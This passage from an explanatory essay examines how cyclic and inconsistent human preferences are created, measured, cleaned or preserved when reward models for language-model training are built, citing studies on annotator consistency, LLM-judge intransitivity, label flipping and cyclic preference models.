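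The interactive ranking fits this explanation less well. People had made those corrections themselves, yet in the travel task only 13 of 39 chose the result. The corrections may have been too small to notice, since the average interactive scores were close to the original ones. Another possible reason is that the software first questioned the answer that fitted worst with the others, which the person may have had good reason to give.

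Most of the evidence that people reject consistency even after an explanation concerns independence, while the strongest evidence that they accept it concerns transitivity, the rule that the schedule cycle breaks. People can easily see that three choices run in a circle, but find it much harder to see that two pairs of gambles differ only in a part that both gambles in each pair share. The results for independence therefore don't show that people would want to keep a simple cycle.

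No experiment described here offered people with a cycle all the relevant choices at once. A better test would show the worker the three verdicts and let them give up any one, accept the software's ranking, or leave the cycle alone. If they gave up a verdict, the researchers could compare their choice with the software's. The researchers should also ask again a few weeks later, since many of the cycles that the Cornell students had removed were back by then.

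## Inconsistent feedback in the training of language models

Companies that train chatbots repair inconsistent preferences on a far larger scale than any of these experiments, and they rarely show the result to the people who supplied the data. Algorithms that look for contradictions do some of the repair, but much of it happens earlier, through ordinary decisions about how to collect and combine people's answers.

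### From annotators to a reward model

A comparison goes through several steps between the annotator and the reward model, and each step can remove inconsistency.

| Step | What the company does | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | tells annotators what to reward and penalise | differences in what people count as a good answer |
| Answer form | offers a fixed set of replies | gaps, if annotators can't answer "neither" |
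| Combining | takes the majority answer for each pair | the minority's answers |
| Filtering | drops some annotators or comparisons | answers that look unreliable |
| Fitting | gives each chatbot answer one score | any cycles that remain |

Instructions can change people's answers before there is any data to repair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with three to five annotators per comparison, asked those judging code to check whether it had enough comments. An annotator who likes code without comments may then record the opposite preference. There may be good reasons for the standard, but the data no longer shows what that annotator wanted.

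Giving annotators detailed instructions and tools can also make their data more useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding comparisons that people had checked by reading only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. When annotators also had search engines, other tools and guidelines for each kind of task, it rose to 74.2. Some of these tasks involve facts or working code, where the extra help can correct real mistakes.

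*On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture for a course on training language models, notes that outsiders almost never see the instructions companies write for annotators. The rating forms also differ. Annotators for an early version of the chatbot Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie, while the public site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. Most developers then reduce each judgment to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better".

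In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept the judgments of five. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one person saw a tie and the other preferred one answer. Without a tie option, some of these cases would have looked like disagreement about which answer was better.

The researchers left out the sixth person because that person's agreement with the others was 0.49, versus 0.56 among the other five. But someone in any group has to agree least with the rest. A careless annotator and one with unusual but firm tastes would both have low agreement, so filtering by agreement can't distinguish between them.

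### Contradictions within one person and between people

Combining answers can also create inconsistency, through Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three annotators compare three chatbot answers, and each has a consistent ranking.

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A-B-C | A | B | A |
| Second | B-C-A | B | B | C |
| Third | C-A-B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

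The majority verdicts form a cycle, although each annotator's coefficient of consistency is 1. Asking the annotators to reconsider would not help, because none of them has made a mistake. Each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so a reward model gives all three answers the same score, even though each annotator has a clear favourite.

The same pooled totals could also come from three people who waver between the answers and have no settled ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof that pairwise choices alone don't reveal what mix of preferences a varied group of annotators holds. To learn the mix, researchers need rankings of three or more answers. In the example, asking each annotator to rank all three answers would reveal the three rankings.

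A language model's repeated choices can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that these cycles come from several consistent orderings mixed together, as cycles in a group's choices can.

People also contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own queries and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this gap could easily be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been milder than a reversal, from a preference to "about the same".

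*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions in two existing datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In one, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. When two requests meant the same, the same person's scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

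Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which someone had given an identical exchange clearly different scores. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had misunderstood or misread the task in four. They counted only one as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. But this classification depends heavily on the topic of the exchange. For example, they treated a greeting as something nobody could have a stable preference about. They worked from existing data, so these are their interpretations and not the annotators' own explanations.

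### How often model judges produce cycles

Many developers now use language models to compare answers, which makes it easy to collect every comparison in a set and look for cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge answers from three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive in 4.0% of cases when the chatbots differed clearly in quality, and in 8.5% when they were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of how similar the chatbots were in quality, only slightly below the 25% rate of cycles that coin flips would produce.

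These cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 chatbots over all the instructions. They had shown the judge each pair in both orders. When they used a single random order instead, a few cycles appeared, so some of the inconsistency was due to the order of presentation.

Choosing the judging method with the fewest cycles can mean choosing a less accurate one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of only 2% for one set of labels from GPT-4o, and finds GPT-4o more consistent than a smaller model. But when judges compared pairs of answers, writing out their reasoning first made them both more accurate and more intransitive.

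*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68%, for the model Qwen2.5-Max. It can't be compared directly with the other rates, because it is the share of answers that belong to any loop, not the share of triples that are cyclic. In the earlier example of six schedules ranked A to F, with F preferred to A, only four of the 20 triples are cyclic, but all six schedules belong to a loop, so this measure gives 100%. Yu and colleagues also treat a verdict that changes with the order of presentation as a tie, and ties can link answers into loops.

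All these rates are for models. The human studies above counted changed answers, not cycles, so they don't show whether people are more or less transitive than model judges when comparing chatbot responses.

### Cleaning the data

The simplest way to clean comparison data is to drop the comparisons that conflict. Yu and colleagues group all the answers that can be reached from one another by following the judge's preferences. Within each group, they rank the answers by how many comparisons each one won. They keep only the comparisons that agree with the new ranking, which removes about 20% of the data.

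Judges trained on the remaining 80% of comparisons placed 50.5% of answers in loops, compared with 64.3% for judges trained on all of them. Removing a random 20% had little effect, so the improvement depended on which comparisons were removed. But agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four more questions in 650. The verdicts that the procedure overruled came from Qwen2.5-Max, so there were no human annotators to ask about them.

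Some researchers drop whole categories of human judgments. After the repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the comparisons in which people had called one answer "much better", which left 291 of the 673 in which they had preferred one answer. The resulting model correctly predicted 72.8% of the remaining preferences, but this figure doesn't show how well the model would serve people when their preferences are slight.

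When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Careful people may notice more harm, but the filter may also partly select people who use the top of the scale, since someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model, and they didn't ask the excluded annotators whether their ratings were mistakes.

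A more drastic method is to flip labels that look wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million:

1. People checked a small set of comparisons, with tools and guidelines, and language models labelled a larger set using the human-checked ones as examples.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on the results and used it to find similar comparisons that it was likely to get wrong. They then repeated both steps several times.
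3. For the remaining millions, they kept comparisons that agreed with the reward model and sent the others to language models for a new verdict. They also used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, as a filter.

Their best model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. Adding comparisons from the discarded 14 million, with the labels flipped, raised the average to 88.6. This is good evidence that many of the discarded labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards. However, in the third step, labels that agree with the reward model skip further checks. A common mistake that the reward model shares can therefore pass through, while an unusual but sincere preference has to survive a second judgment. The pipeline has no step in which the original annotators say whether they accept the flipped labels.

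For *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), researchers had a language model correct labels on subjective questions, then asked six colleagues, all male student researchers aged 20 to 28, to choose between the original label and the model's. Their choices show whether the new labels seem reasonable to that group, but an annotator can disagree with all six on a subjective question without having made an error.

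Developers can also soften labels instead of removing them, by recording that 60% of answers favoured B over C rather than just a win for B. If the designer trains on the three majority verdicts, each schedule has one win and one loss, so all three get the same score. If the designer trains on the percentages, the scores rank the schedules A, C, B. Softening doesn't remove the cycle, but it preserves the fact that A's win over B was much clearer than the other two wins.

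Xu and colleagues compared every chatbot with every other, using softened labels, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on its users' votes, was 96.4%, up from 95.0% with the usual method of comparing every chatbot with one fixed opponent. The improvement reflects both the extra comparisons and the softer labels. The correlation is also a check against human opinion, although the voters were not people whose answers the method had overruled.

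When there are several judges, developers can merge their verdicts into one graph and remove preferences until no cycles remain. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) does this with three small language models and tries to remove as few preferences as possible. In one example, the method breaks the cycles 9-4-3, 9-4-3-2 and 9-4-3-7 by removing the preference for answer 4 over answer 3. But removing the preference for 9 over 4 would break the same three cycles, so, as with the schedules, the smallest repair doesn't show which judgment was wrong.

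*Voting with the Graph* (2025) applies a similar repair during training. A language model compares every pair of candidate answers, and the method looks for a set of verdicts without cycles before calculating rewards. The paper justifies this on the grounds that wrong verdicts tend to appear in more cycles than correct ones. That is plausible when one correct ranking exists and the judge occasionally makes errors, but it fails for the three annotators with different rankings, whose cycle contains no errors.

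### Models that keep the cycles

Instead of cleaning the data, developers can use a model that represents cycles in preferences. Scores can't do this because they always put answers in order. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, under certain assumptions, a group's majority preferences become almost certain to contain a cycle as the number of possible answers grows.

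A cycle does little harm if one answer still beats all the others, but Liu, Long and colleagues show that such a winner also becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n answers, so four times as many answers roughly halves it. The proof assumes that the annotators rank answers independently and that no answer is more than a fixed number of times as attractive as another. Real annotators may agree much more often, for example when only one answer is correct.

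If there is no winner, Nash learning produces the kind of random mixture described earlier, which no rival beats on average. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that it mixes answers only in this case, and that, without ties, the mixture contains at least three answers. They see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a chatbot trained to maximise a single score tends to give everyone the same answer.

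The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, splits preferences into scores and a cyclic part, much as HodgeRank does. This split is provably unique. In log-odds, the schedules' scores are 0.30 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.23 for B. The cyclic part adds 0.57 to each of the preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A. The model can represent these preferences exactly by giving each schedule a score and placing the three schedules at evenly spaced points on a circle.

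Huang and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with three answers that beat one another in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. The model learned to recognise the best answer, then the cycle, and eventually predicted nearly every comparison correctly. The researchers built these cycles from ratings of the answers on several qualities, so the test shows that the model can learn a cycle but not that people have cyclic preferences.

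The gain on RewardBench 2 mentioned earlier came from a small base model, which scored 57.6 against 56.4 for the best alternative. With a larger base model, the scores were 71.0 and 70.1. Each question on the benchmark involves picking the best of four answers, so a model that gave each answer a single accurate score could get every question right. The gains therefore don't show that the model has captured real cycles. They are also small enough to depend on details. In one version of the larger model, removing a constraint intended to keep the cyclic part separate raised the score by 0.6.

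The separation was also incomplete in practice. The points in the cyclic part should average to zero, but in one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than halfway from the centre of the circle to its edge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking. A designer therefore can't assume that the fitted scores are the consistent part of people's preferences and the rest is the cyclic part.

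Huang and colleagues then used the model to train a chatbot in rounds. They let the cyclic part in gradually, using the following preference strength in round t:

(1 + 1/√t) × (difference in scores) + (1 − 1/√t) × (cyclic part)

The first round ignores cycles. For the schedules, training would follow the ranking A-C-B in rounds 1 to 3 and A-B-C in rounds 4 to 21, and the full cycle would appear only in round 22. The main results come from round 3. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, the chatbot won 46.8% of its comparisons, compared with 40.9% when Bradley-Terry scores were used with an earlier training method. GPT models judged the comparisons, though the researchers also checked how well these models agreed with people. Some of the improvement may come from strengthening the scores in early rounds rather than from keeping cycles.

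### What a system does with a cycle when it has to act

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a different way of turning cyclic preferences into behaviour. The system starts with one answer and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. If the current answer is x, the chance of moving to y is proportional to

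(how often the original model gives y) × e^U(x, y)

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. If the original model gives all three schedules equally often and U is the logarithm of the odds, a system at A stays there with probability 39%, moves to B with probability 13% and moves to C with probability 48%. It never settles on one schedule, but the share of time it spends at each one does settle, and these shares determine how often the trained system gives each answer.

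This can take longer when the preferences are more cyclic. Koriyama and Liang fit the preferences as closely as possible with separate terms for x and y, and measure the cyclic part by the largest error that remains. For the schedules, this error is 0.57, so the distance from the final shares falls by at least 43% at each step. After two steps, every share is within one percentage point of its final value. Koriyama and Liang prove that, when the cyclic part is small, the first step gives approximately the same result as a reward model and the second adds most of the effect of the cycle.

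The analysis also compares this method with reward models and Nash learning. Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the table shows how much this penalty matters for the schedules.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bradley-Terry scores, with penalty | 42.8% | 26.7% | 30.5% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 23.8% | 11.8% | 64.4% |
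| Nash learning, with penalty | 41.8% | 24.7% | 33.5% |
| Markov chain | 40.8% | 25.9% | 33.3% |

With the penalty, all three methods give similar results, and A is the most common answer. Without it, Nash learning gives C almost two thirds of the time. These shares differ slightly from the earlier ones, which used margins instead of the logarithm of the odds. The strength of the penalty therefore affects the outcome more than the choice between Nash learning and the Markov chain, although the penalty is unrelated to what the person wants.

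A system that keeps a cycle still has to overrule someone when it acts. Giving the worker schedule A goes against the verdict C over A, giving B goes against A over B, and giving C goes against B over C. The system resolves the conflict when it chooses a schedule, rather than in the data, and it chooses at random each time. If the company sets it to always give its most likely answer, the result is the same as if the company had removed the cycle by picking a winner. An assistant that can recognise the cycle can do better by showing the worker the conflict and asking which schedule they want.

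### Returning the overruled comparisons

The most direct way to measure drift from what people would endorse is to return the overruled comparisons to the people who made them. A company could do this in three steps:

1. For each annotator, select some comparisons that the repair overruled and the same number that it kept. The two sets should be similar in difficulty and in how strongly the annotator answered.
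2. A few weeks later, mix them together and show them to the same annotator again, without the original answers. Allow "no preference" as a reply.
3. When the annotator repeats an answer that the repair overruled, show them the repaired ranking and the conflict it resolved, and ask whether they accept the change.

The comparisons that the repair kept are needed as a baseline because people change many of their answers anyway. Suppose annotators repeat 68% of the kept answers, as in the three-day test. If they repeat only 35% of the overruled answers, the repair has mostly removed slips or passing opinions. If they repeat 68% of those too, it has removed preferences as stable as the ones it kept. It would take roughly 115 comparisons of each kind to reliably distinguish a rate of 68% from one of 50%, and more if many came from the same people. The third step is necessary because a person can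 give a stable answer and still abandon it after seeing the conflict.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for comparisons of chatbot answers. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the closest precedent, though it studied judgments about language. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither ("neutral"), and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written them.

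The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (89%). For the label "neutral", a majority vote would have removed 118 explanations that failed to convince at least two of the other three annotators. The published counts imply that the annotators who wrote these explanations still accepted 92 of them, so deleting all 118 as errors would have overruled their considered opinion in 78% of cases.

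The study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues doesn't show how often people would defend their preferences between chatbot answers. Whether one sentence implies another is less a matter of taste than which answer is better, and the annotators read one another's explanations before judging their own, which may have changed some minds. The researchers also asked about every label, not specifically those that a repair had overruled. But their study shows that the test is practical. A company that records which annotator made each comparison could run it by adding annotators' own old comparisons to their normal work.
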